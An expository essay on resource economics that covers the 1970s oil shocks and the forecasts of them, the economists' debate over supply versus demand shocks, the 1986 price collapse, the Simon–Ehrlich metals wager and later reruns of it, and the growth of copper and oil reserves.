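How much of the price rise came from the lost oil depends on how hard buyers find it to use less. Over the six months after September, world output averaged 2.3 million barrels a day below its September level, a loss of about 4%. Suppose that a 1% rise in price cuts oil use by 0.1% in the short run. The price that would cut use by 4% is then

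0.96^(−1/0.1) = 0.96^(−10) ≈ 1.5

times the old one, an increase of 50%. The posted price rose by 287%. A 4% loss could explain that only if a 1% price rise cut use by a mere 0.03%. The true gap was somewhat larger than 4%, since buyers had expected supply to keep growing, but fear of worse to come probably did much of the work. At an auction in December, Iran received bids of more than $17 a barrel for oil with a posted price of about $5.

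Depletion in the Gulf explains almost none of the price increase, since a barrel there still cost well under a dollar to produce. The ageing of American fields mattered more, because the United States no longer had the idle wells that had helped to replace lost oil in 1956. The economist Ali Johany later offered another explanation, arguing that Western companies had pumped quickly because they expected governments to seize their fields, while the governments, once in control, could leave oil in the ground for later.

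In the United States, price controls made the petrol shortage look worse at filling stations but milder in price indices, which did not record the cost of time spent queuing. In the spring of 1973, months before the embargo, more than 1,000 stations had closed for lack of petrol. Hamilton cites an estimate that queuing time added 12% to city drivers' petrol costs in December 1973 and 50% in March 1974.

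### Iran and Iraq, 1978–1981

Between 1974 and 1978 the real price of oil in the United States fell by about 12%, as general prices rose faster than OPEC's.

In the autumn of 1978, strikes against the Shah of Iran spread to the oilfields, and Saudi Arabia and other producers made up about a third of the lost output. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, when Iranian output had recovered to only about half its old level, and the war cut production in both countries. Other producers replaced that loss within a few months. The table gives Hamilton's figures for output. Prices are the posted price of Saudi light crude for 1973–74 and its official selling price after that.

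| | Arab output cuts | Iranian revolution | Iran–Iraq war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output (million barrels a day) | 4.4 | 4.8 | about 3.5 |
| Share of world output | 7.5% | 7% | 6% |
| Price before | $3.01 (October 1973) | $12.70 (December 1978) | $30 (September 1980) |
| Price after | $11.65 (January 1974) | $26 (January 1980) | $34 (October 1981) |

These losses were large, though the closure of the Strait of Hormuz removed 10 million barrels a day in March 2026, according to the World Bank's *Five questions on how the war in the Middle East is affecting* (2026). None of them reflected depletion, because oil left in the ground during a strike or war is still there afterwards.

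The price of oil doubled in 1979, even though the world produced more oil that year than in any year before. Lost supply alone does not easily explain the increase. Buyers who had seen the embargo hurried to fill their tanks, and some paid about $40 a barrel for single cargoes.

American prices overstate the effect of the Iran–Iraq War on the price of oil. The US producer price of crude rose by 45% between November 1980 and February 1981, while the Saudi price rose by 13% over a longer period. Most of the difference arose because President Ronald Reagan lifted the remaining controls on American crude in January 1981.

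### The official forecasts of 1977–1980

In April 1977 the CIA's *The International Energy Situation* warned that world demand for oil would approach productive capacity by the early 1980s and substantially exceed it by 1985. It called sizable price increases "inevitable" by 1982 or 1983 unless conservation cut demand sharply, but forecast that real prices would remain stable or fall at least through 1979.

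Instead, the price of oil doubled in 1979, and OPEC cut its official price from $34 to $29 a barrel in March 1983.

The CIA analysts had worked out demand first. They found that energy use in each rich region had moved almost exactly in step with a four-year average of national output, with a fit of at least 99% for the years 1956 to 1973. They then subtracted 5 to 15% for conservation and filled the remaining gap with OPEC oil. But the real price of energy had changed little between 1956 and 1973, so the data could show how energy use responds to growth but hardly anything about how it responds to a tripling of the price.

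The forecasts of supply outside the communist countries and OPEC were good. For 1985 they were 10 to 11 million barrels a day from the United States, 4 to 5 million from western Europe and 3 to 4.5 million from Mexico, and actual output in each case was near the bottom of the forecast range or higher. About three-quarters of the total error was in demand. The forecast for the non-communist world was 68 to 73 million barrels a day in 1985, but actual use was about 46 million.

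Most of the rest came from the Soviet Union. The analysts expected Soviet output to peak by the early 1980s at 11 to 12 million barrels a day and then drop sharply, forcing the Soviet bloc to import 3.5 to 4.5 million. Output instead grew slowly to about 12.5 million in the late 1980s. In 1988 the Soviet Union still supplied about an eighth of the world's oil exports, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Soviet Oil Production Drop May Be Major, Lasting Global Supply Woe*.

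Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence consulted about two dozen oil experts for *The Soviet Oil Situation* (1978), and nearly all rejected the forecast that the Soviet Union would become a net importer of oil. Several pointed out that a planned economy could order its factories to switch to coal or gas. Marshall Goldman of Harvard added that the Soviet Union could not have afforded such imports. The staff found no sign that analysts had altered their figures to suit the White House, though President Jimmy Carter had plainly used the analysts' study to win support for his energy plan. He told reporters that it showed world oil reserves were overstated, but it covered output up to 1985 and did not estimate world reserves.

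In *The Energy Problem*, a televised address on 18 April, Carter (1977) told Americans that oil and gas were "simply running out". He said that world oil output could probably rise for another six or eight years, but that demand would overtake it sometime in the 1980s. If consumption kept growing by 5% a year, he added, the world could use up all its proven oil reserves by the end of that decade.

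That last date is too early even on his own assumptions. He gave world use as 60 million barrels a day, or 21.9 billion a year, and proven reserves were then about 600 billion barrels. The static index is therefore about 27 years, and the exponential index is

T = ln(1 + 0.05 × 27.4)/0.05 ≈ 17 years

which gives 1994. His speechwriters may have added up use from 1970, because twenty years of 5% growth from that date would take about 600 billion barrels, but seven of those years had already passed. In the event, use fell and reserves grew.

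One of Carter's claims came true, but not for the reason he gave. World oil output peaked in 1979, fell by about 14% by 1983 and did not pass its old record until the 1990s. Output fell because people were buying less oil, not because the world had reached its limit. The real price was falling too, and producers had millions of barrels a day of unused capacity.

His forecasts also described only what would happen if Americans did not act, and they did use less, mostly because the price doubled two years later. This is a fair defence of his import figures, but not of the statement that oil was running out.

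Carter had meanwhile ordered a study of the world up to the end of the century. The resulting report, Barney (1980), *The Global 2000 Report to the President*, used projections from more than a dozen federal agencies. The agencies expected real food prices to rise by 95% between 1970 and 2000, mainly because farming would depend more on oil and good land was scarce. They also expected world oil production to approach geologists' estimates of maximum capacity in the 1990s. Barney cautioned that the projections assumed existing policies would continue and were not predictions, but also wrote that most of them probably understated the problems.

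The study's projections of population and food output were reasonable. It projected a population of 6.35 billion in 2000 and a 90% increase in food output since 1970. The population reached about 6.1 billion, and food output grew roughly as much as projected. But food prices fell instead of rising, because higher yields made grain cheaper to grow and the price of oil, which was expected to make food expensive, collapsed in 1986.

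In the Heritage Foundation's *Half-Truths and Consequences*, the agricultural economist Gale Johnson argues that the food projection helped persuade Congress to pass a farm law that led to costly overproduction. The article misstates the projection as 5% a year, when a rise of 95% over thirty years is about 2.3% a year. The Heritage Foundation also criticised a projected rise of 5% a year in the real price of minerals other than fuels. That rate would have more than tripled prices in 25 years, but most metals were cheaper in 2000 than in 1980.

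| Forecast | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| CIA: demand for OPEC oil, 1985 | 47–51 million barrels a day | about 17 million |
| CIA: Saudi output needed, 1985 | 19–23 million barrels a day | about 3.5 million |
| CIA: Soviet bloc oil trade, 1985 | imports of 3.5–4.5 million barrels a day | net exports |
| Carter: US oil imports by 1985 without action | 16 million barrels a day | about 5 million |
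| Carter: US energy use by 1985 without action | 33% above 1977 | about 2% below 1977 |
| Barney: real price of food, 1970–2000 | up 95% | down (US wheat by more than half) |

### Lost supply or rising demand

Economists still disagree about what drove oil prices in the 1970s. Hamilton stresses supply shocks, meaning price changes caused by an unexpected loss or gain of production. He accepts that demand was strong and the dollar weak, but concludes that the timing and size of the output cuts of 1973–74 were closely tied to the war.

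The economists Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian put more weight on demand. In *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?* (2002), they argue that loose monetary policy raised spending around the world, which pushed up commodity prices in general and then the price of oil. Their best evidence is that industrial commodity prices surged before the oil price did in 1973–74, and an embargo cannot explain increases that came before it. In an earlier version, *A Monetary Explanation of the Great Stagflation of the 1970s* (2000), they found that industrial commodity prices led oil prices throughout the OPEC period.

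They also doubted that the war explained the embargo. Arab producers had discussed one before the fighting started, and they lifted it without achieving their stated political aims. Hamilton answers that if the motive had been economic, non-Arab producers should have cut output too, but Iran raised it. The most militant countries pressed hardest for the embargo, and some of them had no oil to sell.

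These arguments are about motives, which are hard to measure. Kilian (2009), in *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike*, tried to separate the causes statistically, using three monthly series from 1973 to 2007: the growth of world crude output, the real price of oil, and an index of global economic activity based on the cost of shipping dry cargoes such as coal and grain. Shipping rates are a sensible measure of activity because shipowners cannot add ships quickly, so rates rise when factories around the world order more materials.

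The model predicts each month's values from the previous 24 months. The difference between the prediction and the actual value is that month's surprise, e, and Kilian traces the surprises to three kinds of shock, ε:

e(output) = a · ε(supply)

e(activity) = b · ε(supply) + c · ε(aggregate demand)

e(price) = d · ε(supply) + f · ε(aggregate demand) + g · ε(oil-specific demand)

Aggregate demand is demand for industrial commodities in general, and oil-specific demand is whatever moves the price of oil besides supply and aggregate demand. Kilian interprets oil-specific shocks mainly as precautionary buying by people who fear a future shortage. Two assumptions explain the terms missing from the first two lines. He assumes that oil producers do not respond to changes in demand within the same month, so every surprise in output counts as a supply shock, and that a change in the price of oil alone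 takes longer than a month to affect world industry.

For example, suppose oil output in one month is 2% lower than predicted, which adds 1% to the price based on past data. Shipping rates are higher than the output shortfall would suggest, which adds another 2%. If the price is 8% above its prediction, the remaining 5% is classified as oil-specific demand.

Kilian found that supply shocks had small, temporary effects on the price of oil. The effects of aggregate demand shocks built up slowly and lasted, while oil-specific shocks moved the price immediately and by a lot. He attributed most of the rise of 1979–80 to strong world demand combined with precautionary buying. Because the model requires two years of earlier data, its results start in 1975 and do not cover the embargo. In a separate 2008 paper, he compared the output of countries at war with that of similar producers elsewhere and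 concluded that the lost supply explained only a small part of the price increases in these crises.

The oil-specific category is a weak point because it captures whatever the other categories leave unexplained, including any change in what buyers expect of future supply. If the Iranian revolution frightened refiners into filling their tanks, Kilian would attribute the price rise to a demand shock, while a historian would attribute it to the revolution. Part of the disagreement is therefore about labels. In practice, though, a panic can end without any increase in output, while a real loss of output must be replaced.

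The model's other weak point is its assumption that output cannot respond within a month. If producers do pump a little more when the price jumps, a small fall in world output may be a larger loss in one country partly offset by quick increases in others, and the model will understate supply shocks. Caldara, Iacoviello and Cavallo (2016) found that supply and oil-specific demand shocks matter about equally on average, and that global demand plays a minor role. Christiane Baumeister and Hamilton reached a similar conclusion about supply in 2019, after allowing some response within the month. Kilian replied that they had allowed a larger response than the evidence on oil wells supports. *Recent drivers of the real oil price* (2019) repeated his calculation with newer data and reached broadly the same results.

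None of these economists attributes the price rises of the 1970s to a worldwide shortage of oil. Hamilton comes closest, because he counts the decline of American fields among the causes. Fear of depletion may also have contributed, since buyers who had read official forecasts of a shortage had another reason to hoard in 1979.

### The collapse of 1986

High prices take years to change how much oil people use, because most oil is burned in cars, furnaces and power stations that last a decade or more. By the early 1980s Americans were replacing large cars with smaller ones, and power companies in many countries had switched from oil to coal, gas or nuclear power. World oil use fell by about 10% between 1979 and 1983, partly because of a deep recession.

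New supply was slow to arrive too. Between 1973 and 1985 the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico together added more than 7 million barrels a day. Companies had found the largest Alaskan field in 1968 and the first big North Sea fields by 1970, before the embargo, but higher prices made expensive offshore fields much more attractive to develop. Fortune (2023) credits the high prices with drawing drillers to new sources and encouraging substitutes. OPEC's share of world output fell from about half in 1973 to less than 30% in 1985.

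The OPEC countries tried to hold up the price by selling less, and Saudi Arabia made most of the cuts. It reduced its production from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to about 2.5 million in the summer of 1985. The nominal price still fell by 25% over that period. Other members regularly sold more than their quotas, and other producers could replace the oil Saudi Arabia stopped selling. Saudi oil revenue dropped from about $119 billion in 1981 to $26 billion in 1985.

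In the second half of 1985 the Saudi government changed course to win back its market share. It offered refiners contracts that set the price of crude at what the refined products sold for, minus a fixed margin. Refiners could hardly lose money on these contracts, so they bought as much as they could process. Saudi output roughly doubled in 1986, and the price fell from $27 a barrel in 1985 to a low of $12.

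This table shows the average price that American refiners paid for a barrel of imported crude. The real prices use the CPI as deflator.

| Year | Nominal price | Real price in 1986 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $3.22 | $8.40 |
| 1974 | $12.52 | $27.80 |
| 1978 | $14.57 | $24.50 |
| 1981 | $37.05 | $44.70 |
| 1985 | $26.99 | $27.50 |
| 1986 | $14.00 | $14.00 |

The price of oil halved in 1986, although the world had burned roughly 280 billion barrels since the embargo, more than half the reserves known in 1972. In real terms, oil was then 69% cheaper than in 1981 and 50% cheaper than in 1974, but still 67% more expensive than in 1972.

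The fall in oil prices also hurt producers in the United States, and the oil states went into a regional recession. OPEC had more wells than it needed, and according to John Kemp, a Reuters columnist, this spare capacity remained a problem until the 2000s.

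## The Simon–Ehrlich wager of 1980 and its reruns

In 1980, Paul Ehrlich bet Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive by 1990, after adjusting for inflation. Simon bet that they would become cheaper. He won, and people have argued ever since about whether he was right or lucky.

### The terms

Simon wanted forecasters to risk something on their forecasts. Ehrlich had said in 1969 that he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. In Social Science Quarterly, Simon offered a more realistic bet, staking $10,000 on his belief that raw materials, including grain and oil, would not cost more in the long run. His opponent could choose the materials and any closing date more than a year away. Simon excluded materials whose prices governments controlled because his argument was about what people do in free markets.

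Ehrlich accepted together with John Holdren and John Harte, two scientists in Berkeley. In a magazine profile of Simon, Regis (1997) quotes Ehrlich as accepting the offer "before other greedy people jump in". The three chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten and bought, on paper, $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980, with the bet to end ten years later. It did not cover food, the subject of Ehrlich's best-known forecasts, and Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) finds the choice of metals hard to explain. Ehrlich later wrote that he and his colleagues considered renewable resources more important but took the bet anyway.

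Simon cut the stake to $1,000, saying that the principle mattered more than the money, and Ehrlich's side complained. Reason's *Betting on Humanity's Future* describes the final agreement as a futures contract. It required Simon to sell the three scientists the same quantities of metal in 1990 at their 1980 prices, adjusted for inflation. No metal would change hands. If the basket's real price had risen, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, the scientists would pay him. Simon could win at most $1,000 in 1980 money, because a price cannot fall by more than 100%, but there was no limit on what he could lose.

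*Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) reports that the contract also had a clause voiding the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990, a few days before the closing date, but does not quote the wording. The clause nearly applied, because Iraq had invaded Kuwait that August and American troops were already in Saudi Arabia, but the United States and Iraq did not start fighting until January 1991.

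### The cheque for $576.07

Ehrlich's cheque to Simon, dated 11 October 1990, was for $576.07. Pooley and Tupy also report that the real price of the basket fell by 36%. The two figures seem to conflict, since $576.07 is 57.6% of $1,000, but they agree if the parties settled in the money of 1990. The CPI stood at 84.0 in September 1980 and 132.7 in September 1990. To keep the same real price, metals that cost $1,000 at the start had to cost

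$1,000 × 132.7/84.0 = $1,580

at the end. Ehrlich paid the amount by which they fell short, so their actual price was

$1,580 − $576 = $1,004

The basket's nominal price had hardly changed in ten years. Its real price had fallen by 576/1,580, or 36%.

Several accounts miss the adjustment for inflation. Our World in Data writes that the $1,000 basket had dropped by $576, and Reason writes that its price fell by more than 50%. A real fall of 57.6% would have left the basket worth only about $670 in 1990 money. But four of the five metals were worth nearly $800 without the tungsten. The tin and chromium were worth $279 on the closing date, and the copper and nickel about $515 at that year's average prices.

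The average nominal price of copper rose from $1.01 a pound in 1980 to $1.23 in 1990, and that of nickel from $2.96 to $4.02. Consumer prices rose by 58% over the decade, so both metals still became cheaper in real terms. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) and *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) make another common mistake by stating that all five nominal prices fell.

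### Why tin and tungsten fell most

In 1980, $200 bought 22.9 pounds of tin at $8.72 a pound. Ten years later tin cost $3.88 a pound, so Ehrlich's tin was worth $89, but he needed $316 to break even. Tin accounted for $227 of the $576 he paid.

Since 1956 the governments of producing and consuming countries had supported the tin price through the International Tin Council, which bought tin when it was cheap and sold it when it was expensive. Prices rose sharply in the late 1970s, and producers in Malaysia tried to push them higher by cornering the market in 1981 and 1982. Companies found rich deposits in the Brazilian Amazon, and Brazil went from being a minor producer to mining about a quarter of the world's tin by the end of the 1980s. Packaging firms switched to aluminium and plastic. To hold the price up, the Council kept the equivalent of three months of world output off the market,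 until it ran out of money in October 1985. Tin fell from $5.50 a pound that month to $2.50 in March 1986.

Brazil's new mines and the switch to aluminium were the kind of response Simon expected high prices to bring. The cartel's collapse was not such a response. The 1980 price was partly artificial, so some of the later fall only brought tin back to what it would have cost without the Council.

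Tungsten's real price also fell by more than 60%, according to Our World in Data's yearly averages. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet*, by a former metals trader, attributes this to new supplies from China and the Soviet Union. Demand also weakened because drilling companies, which use tungsten carbide in their bits, drilled far fewer wells once oil prices fell. The trader attributes the fall in copper's price to a new way of extracting the metal from ores other than sulphides. An Arizona mine had used the method since 1968, but it spread widely in the 1980s.

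The choice of starting date also helped Simon. Sabin (2013) points out in *Betting the Future of the Planet* that 1980 came at the end of a decade of mostly rising metal prices. The metal that $1,000 bought in 1980 would have cost about $640 in the late 1950s and about $510 in 2005, all in 1980 dollars. Ehrlich would have won a bet that ran from the late 1950s to 1980 and lost one that ran from 1980 to 2005.

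### Replaying the bet in other years

Three groups of writers have replayed the bet with US Geological Survey prices going back to 1900:

| Rerun | Prices adjusted by | Spans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | consumer prices | 98 of ten years, 1900–2007 | Ehrlich wins 61.2% |
| Kiel and colleagues | consumer prices | 83 of 25 years, 1900–2007 | Ehrlich wins 59.0% |
| Pooley and Tupy | hourly pay | 110 of ten years, 1900–2019 | Simon wins 54.2% |
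| Pooley and Tupy | hourly pay | 73 of ten years, without war years | Simon wins 69.9% |
| Our World in Data | consumer prices | each metal separately, decade by decade since 1900 | about even |

Kiel and colleagues imagined an investor who spent equal sums on the five metals every year from 1900 to 1997 and sold each purchase ten years later. On average, this investor gained 10.5% after inflation, or 13.8% when holding the metals for 25 years. The actual bet covered one of the 15 worst ten-year periods for Ehrlich, and the researchers concluded that Simon had been lucky.

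Their figures are weaker evidence of rising scarcity than they look. The spans overlap, so the bet of 1920–30 shares nine of its ten years with the bet of 1921–31. Only ten non-overlapping decades fit into 108 years, and a fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads at least six times in 38% of trials, so Ehrlich's winning 61% of the bets could easily be chance.

The average gains are misleading too, because volatile prices produce a positive average return even without an upward trend. A price that doubles and then halves ends where it began, but the average of +100% and −50% is +25%. If real metal prices had been rising by 10.5% a decade, the 25-year bets would have gained about 28% on average, twice what Kiel and colleagues found.

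Pooley and Tupy used time prices based on the pay of American blue-collar workers, which puts Ehrlich at a disadvantage. Between 1900 and 2019 the nominal price of their basket rose about thirtyfold, and so did consumer prices, so the basket's real price was about the same in both years. Hourly pay rose about 236-fold. All of the 87% fall in the time price therefore came from higher real pay, which grew by about 1.7% a year. Over a typical ten-year bet, the real price of the metals had to rise nearly 19% before Ehrlich could win. Their figure of 54.2% is also slightly wrong, because no whole number of wins out of 110 gives that percentage.

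Human Progress's *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* extends the time prices to 2022 and reports that the metals had become 546% more abundant since 1900. An hour's work therefore bought about six and a half times as much of them in 2022 as in 1900. Time prices measure what workers can afford, whereas Simon and Ehrlich bet on inflation-adjusted prices.

Our World in Data scored each metal separately, so a decade in which tin lost 70% counts the same as one in which nickel gained 5%. The article puts more weight on the long-run record, in which the real prices of the five metals swing widely but end up near where they started. The world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. If growing use were exhausting these metals, their prices should have risen over that time. The long-run record is much better evidence for Simon than his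 win in 1990, though prices have not kept falling as he expected.

Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, asked what a careful investor in Ehrlich's position would have done with the information available in 1980. They treat the wager as a short sale, in which Simon sold metals he didn't own at 1980 prices and would gain if they were cheaper when he had to deliver them. Ehrlich's side put $200 on each metal, while an investor would have considered which materials to hold, how much of each and for how long. Emmett and Grabowski find that with a well-chosen portfolio Ehrlich should win more often than not. But all five metals became cheaper in real terms in the 1980s, so he would have needed other materials or another decade to win, however he divided the money among the five.

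### Leaving out the war years

Pooley and Tupy applied the war clause to their reruns by dropping every bet that ended while the United States was at war. That removed 37 of the 110 bets and raised Simon's share of wins from 54.2% to 69.9%.

Simon won about 60 of the 110 spans and 51 of the 73 that remained after this exclusion, so he won only about nine of the 37 that the researchers removed. The published average returns imply that the metals became about 29% more expensive relative to pay in those 37 spans.

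Both parties had agreed to the clause, and it makes sense to exclude wartime price jumps from a test of scarcity. But Pooley and Tupy removed only the bets that ended in a war and kept the ones that started in one. A bet from 1917 to 1927, for example, began when wartime demand had made metals very expensive, which made it easier for Simon to win. The Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking* attributes Ehrlich's lead in reruns from 1900 to 2008 largely to the collapse in prices after the First World War, since bets that began after the collapse started from a low base. The starting price can matter as much as the closing one, so a consistent test would exclude bets that either start or end in a war.

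The result also depends on what counts as a war. The United States last declared war in the Second World War, but Pooley and Tupy also count Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror that followed the attacks of 2001. The War on Terror used very little of the world's metal, but it coincided with a boom in Chinese demand that raised prices in the 2000s and strongly favored Ehrlich. Excluding those years therefore removes price rises that the war did not cause. In the Second World War, by contrast, the government capped metal prices, so the official prices were too low for bets ending in those years. A rerun that excluded major wars at both ends but kept the 2000s would probably come out much closer to even.

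### Bets since 1990

Simon would have won a repeat of the bet from 1990 to 2000, according to an analysis by the economist Mark Perry that Kiel and colleagues cite. Reason reports that Simon would have lost badly from 2002 to 2012. Kirchner extended the original bet to 2024, using a long-run price index for four of the metals and a separate series for tungsten that ends in 2019. Only copper and chromium ended above their 1980 real prices. A broader index of 42 commodities was below its 1980 level.

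Ehrlich would have won a bet from 2015 to 2025. The table compares the average prices of three of the metals on the London Metal Exchange in those years. US consumer prices rose about 36% over the period.

| Metal | Price per tonne, 2015 | Price per tonne, 2025 | Value of a $200 stake in 2015 money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | $5,500 | $9,900 | $265 |
| Nickel | $11,900 | $15,200 | $188 |
| Tin | $16,000 | $34,000 | $312 |

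These three stakes come to $765, so Ehrlich needed only $235 from the $400 staked on chromium and tungsten. Tungsten became much more expensive after China restricted exports in February 2025, and the tungsten stake alone was worth more than $200. Simon could have won only if chromium had lost more than 80% of its real price. But 2015 was a low point for metals, so the starting date helped Ehrlich, just as 1980 had helped Simon.

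The reruns suggest that each man had a roughly even chance of winning over any ten years, which makes the 1990 result weak evidence about scarcity. Simon's original offer and both men's theories concerned the long run. Still, Ehrlich chose the metals and the decade himself, and he accepted price as a fair measure in advance.

### The counter-offer of 1995

Ehrlich did not think losing had proved anything. He told the journalist John Tierney that Simon was like a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports that all is well as he passes the tenth floor. Simon offered to repeat the bet for $20,000. Reason's *Losing Proposition*, which gives the cheque as $1,000, reported that nobody had accepted.

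On 12 May 1995 Simon challenged environmentalists in the San Francisco Chronicle to bet that any trend in material human welfare would get worse. Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, replied three days later. They offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*. Econlib (2008) quotes an explanation from Ehrlich's side that the two had hoped to make Simon retract a claim they considered socially dangerous.

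They expected all 15 trends to be worse in 2004 than in 1994:

- higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and low-level ozone in the air, and higher sulphur dioxide emissions in Asia
- less fertile cropland, farm soil, rice and wheat, and sea fish per person, and less firewood per person in developing countries
- less untouched tropical forest and fewer species
- more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts, and a wider gap in wealth between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity

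Simon refused, comparing the offer to a bet on the Olympics in which he predicted better performances and his opponents wanted to bet on the weather or the state of the track. He wanted to bet on direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy, food supply and deaths from skin cancer. He also argued that governments caused many environmental problems, and that people clean up their surroundings as they grow richer.

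*Care to Wager Again?* (Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, 2021) works out who would have won if Simon had accepted the 15 bets Ehrlich and Schneider offered him. By 2004 Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven and Simon one, while the data were inconclusive on the other three. On the latest data available to the paper, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three. Deaths from AIDS, for instance, peaked at about two million a year around 2004 and have since fallen by more than two-thirds.

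Some of the eleven wins are poor evidence that people were becoming worse off. Cropland per person falls whenever population grows faster than the farmed area, even if each person gets more to eat. Families burn less firewood when they can afford gas or electricity. The temperature bet had a favourable starting date, because the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 cooled the world for the next two years. The average temperature for 2002–2004 was about a third of a degree Celsius higher than for 1992–1994, but part of that rise was recovery from the eruption.

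The results are very different on Simon's preferred measures. Life expectancy rose by 2.6 years between 1994 and 2004, to 68.7, and reached 72.6 by 2018. The food supply per person grew, as did fish consumption if farmed fish are included. The exception was skin cancer, which became somewhat more common. In *Truth Serum*, the economist Bryan Caplan defends Simon's refusal, arguing that anyone can propose terms too one-sided for any sensible opponent to accept. His argument is fair, but it also applies to Simon's list, since Simon too chose measures on which he expected to win.

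Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), by a friend of Ehrlich's, argues that Ehrlich was right about what mattered most. The 1980 bet concerned traded goods, whose prices rise when they are scarce, so people can profit by finding more or developing substitutes. Several of the 1995 trends concerned public goods such as a stable climate and clean air, which have no owner or market price. Ehrlich told the writer that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how strongly markets push commodity prices down.

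The distinction is sound, and the prices of the five metals are not evidence about carbon dioxide. But the distinction does not excuse Ehrlich's 1968 forecasts, which were about food, a good with a price. Neither list could have settled the argument about the climate by 2004. More carbon dioxide in the air causes future harm but is not itself a loss of welfare, and life expectancy can keep rising for decades before the harm is large enough to show. A useful bet would have needed a measure of damage, such as crops lost to heat, and a much later closing date.

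### Later bets on timber and oil

In 1996 Simon accepted a bet with David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University, that the real price of timber would fall over five years. He paid up a year later because he no longer expected to win, and the price stayed above its 1996 level. Timber had also been the exception in Barnett and Morse's study.

In October 2000 the economist Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi bet South $1,000 that the real price of oil would fall from about $30 a barrel to $25 by 2010. Five years later Matthew Simmons, an investment banker who expected a shortage, bet Tierney and Simon's widow, Rita, $5,000 that oil would rise from about $65 a barrel to an average of more than $200 in 2010, according to Sabin. It averaged about $80 that year, so Madjd-Sadjadi and Simmons both lost.

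## Why the forecast dates passed without exhaustion

Simon's bets tested which way prices would move, but he also had a theory of why shortages end, which he set out in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981, later revised). In his account, population and income grow, demand rises, and a material becomes more expensive. The higher price gives people a reason to look for new deposits, use less, recycle, switch to other materials and invent better methods. Many fail and lose money, but some succeed. He claimed that their solutions "leave us better off than if the problems had not arisen", because the knowledge outlasts the shortage and prices end up lower than before.

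Simon cautioned that shortages can hurt people badly in the short run, and that the process depends on a free economy with secure property rights, in which people pay the costs they impose on others.

Past shortages probably did not leave metals cheaper compared with other goods. Our World in Data cites a study that found mineral prices "basically trend-less" since 1840.

### Copper and oil reserves

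If rising demand prompts a search for new supplies, reserves should grow even while companies extract from them. The table compares reserves in 1970 with output since then and with later reserves. The copper figures come from USGS. Hansard's *Oil Reserves* (1980) gives the 1970 figure for all oil, and S&P Global's *OPEC nudges up global oil reserves estimate, despite capex fears* (2025) gives OPEC's figure for 2024. Adelman's *The Real Oil Problem* (*Regulation*, 2004) gives separate figures for OPEC and the rest of the world.

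| | Reserves in 1970 | Output since 1970 | Reserves at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, to 2024 (million tonnes) | 280 | 712 | 980 |
| All oil, to 2024 (billion barrels) | 621 | about 1,330 | 1,567 |
| Oil outside OPEC, to 2003 (billion barrels) | 200 | 460 | 209 |
| OPEC oil, to 2003 (billion barrels) | 412 | 307 | 819 |

The output figure for all oil is based on an estimate by the consultancy Rystad Energy, reported in DieselNet's *Rystad* (2025), that the world produced 1,572 billion barrels of crude between 1900 and 2024. About 240 billion of those were produced before 1971.

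Companies have extracted more than twice the 1970 reserves of both materials. For every tonne of copper they mined, they added about two to reserves. They have kept up this pace in recent decades. ICSG's *Long Term Availability of Copper* reports that reserves grew by 457 million tonnes between 2000 and 2022, while mines produced 396 million.

Most of the recent additions came from deposits that companies already knew about, because drilling at the edge of a working mine costs far less than exploring new areas. S&P Global (2026) counts 263 major copper discoveries between 1990 and 2025. In the past year it added only five deposits, but its total grew by 37 million tonnes, mostly through expansions. Mines produced 23 million tonnes in 2025, according to Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*. S&P Global warns that the supply of new deposits is thinning. Cox, Wright and Coakley (1981), in *The Nature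 and Use of Copper Reserve and Resource Data*, had already found that recent American discoveries were increasingly small or poor, yet world copper reserves have roughly doubled since then. A lack of new finds is therefore a weak sign of exhaustion within a few decades, though expansions cannot continue forever without new finds.

The oil figures are less reliable. OPEC's members hold 79% of the reported total, and outsiders cannot check their numbers. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Just how much oil does the Middle East really have*, five Middle Eastern countries may have been reporting all the oil they had ever discovered, including 255 billion barrels they had already sold. Subtracting that oil and 170 billion barrels of Canadian oil sands cuts the 2004 world total from 1,278 billion barrels to 853 billion. Yearly changes can also look odd. BB.LV's *Oil Exists* (2026) reports that OPEC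 lowered its figure for Iraq by 5 billion barrels in 2025, about three times what Iraq pumped that year.

Some of the growth in reserves also came from counting tar-like oil that is expensive to extract and refine. According to *World Proved Reserves* (2014), Canada's reserves rose from 10 billion barrels in 1970 to 173 billion in 2013, and Venezuela's rose from 14 billion to 298 billion. Most of the increase is this kind of oil.

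Rystad counts far less oil as proven, about 420 billion barrels, or enough for 14 years of output. Adding the oil produced since 1970 still gives about 1,750 billion barrels, nearly three times the 1970 reserves, so the old reserve figures were far too low even without relying on OPEC's numbers. But future supplies look less secure for oil than for copper, because Rystad also reports that new finds in 2024 replaced only 6% of output, and it has cut its estimate of undiscovered oil by 456 billion barrels in ten years.

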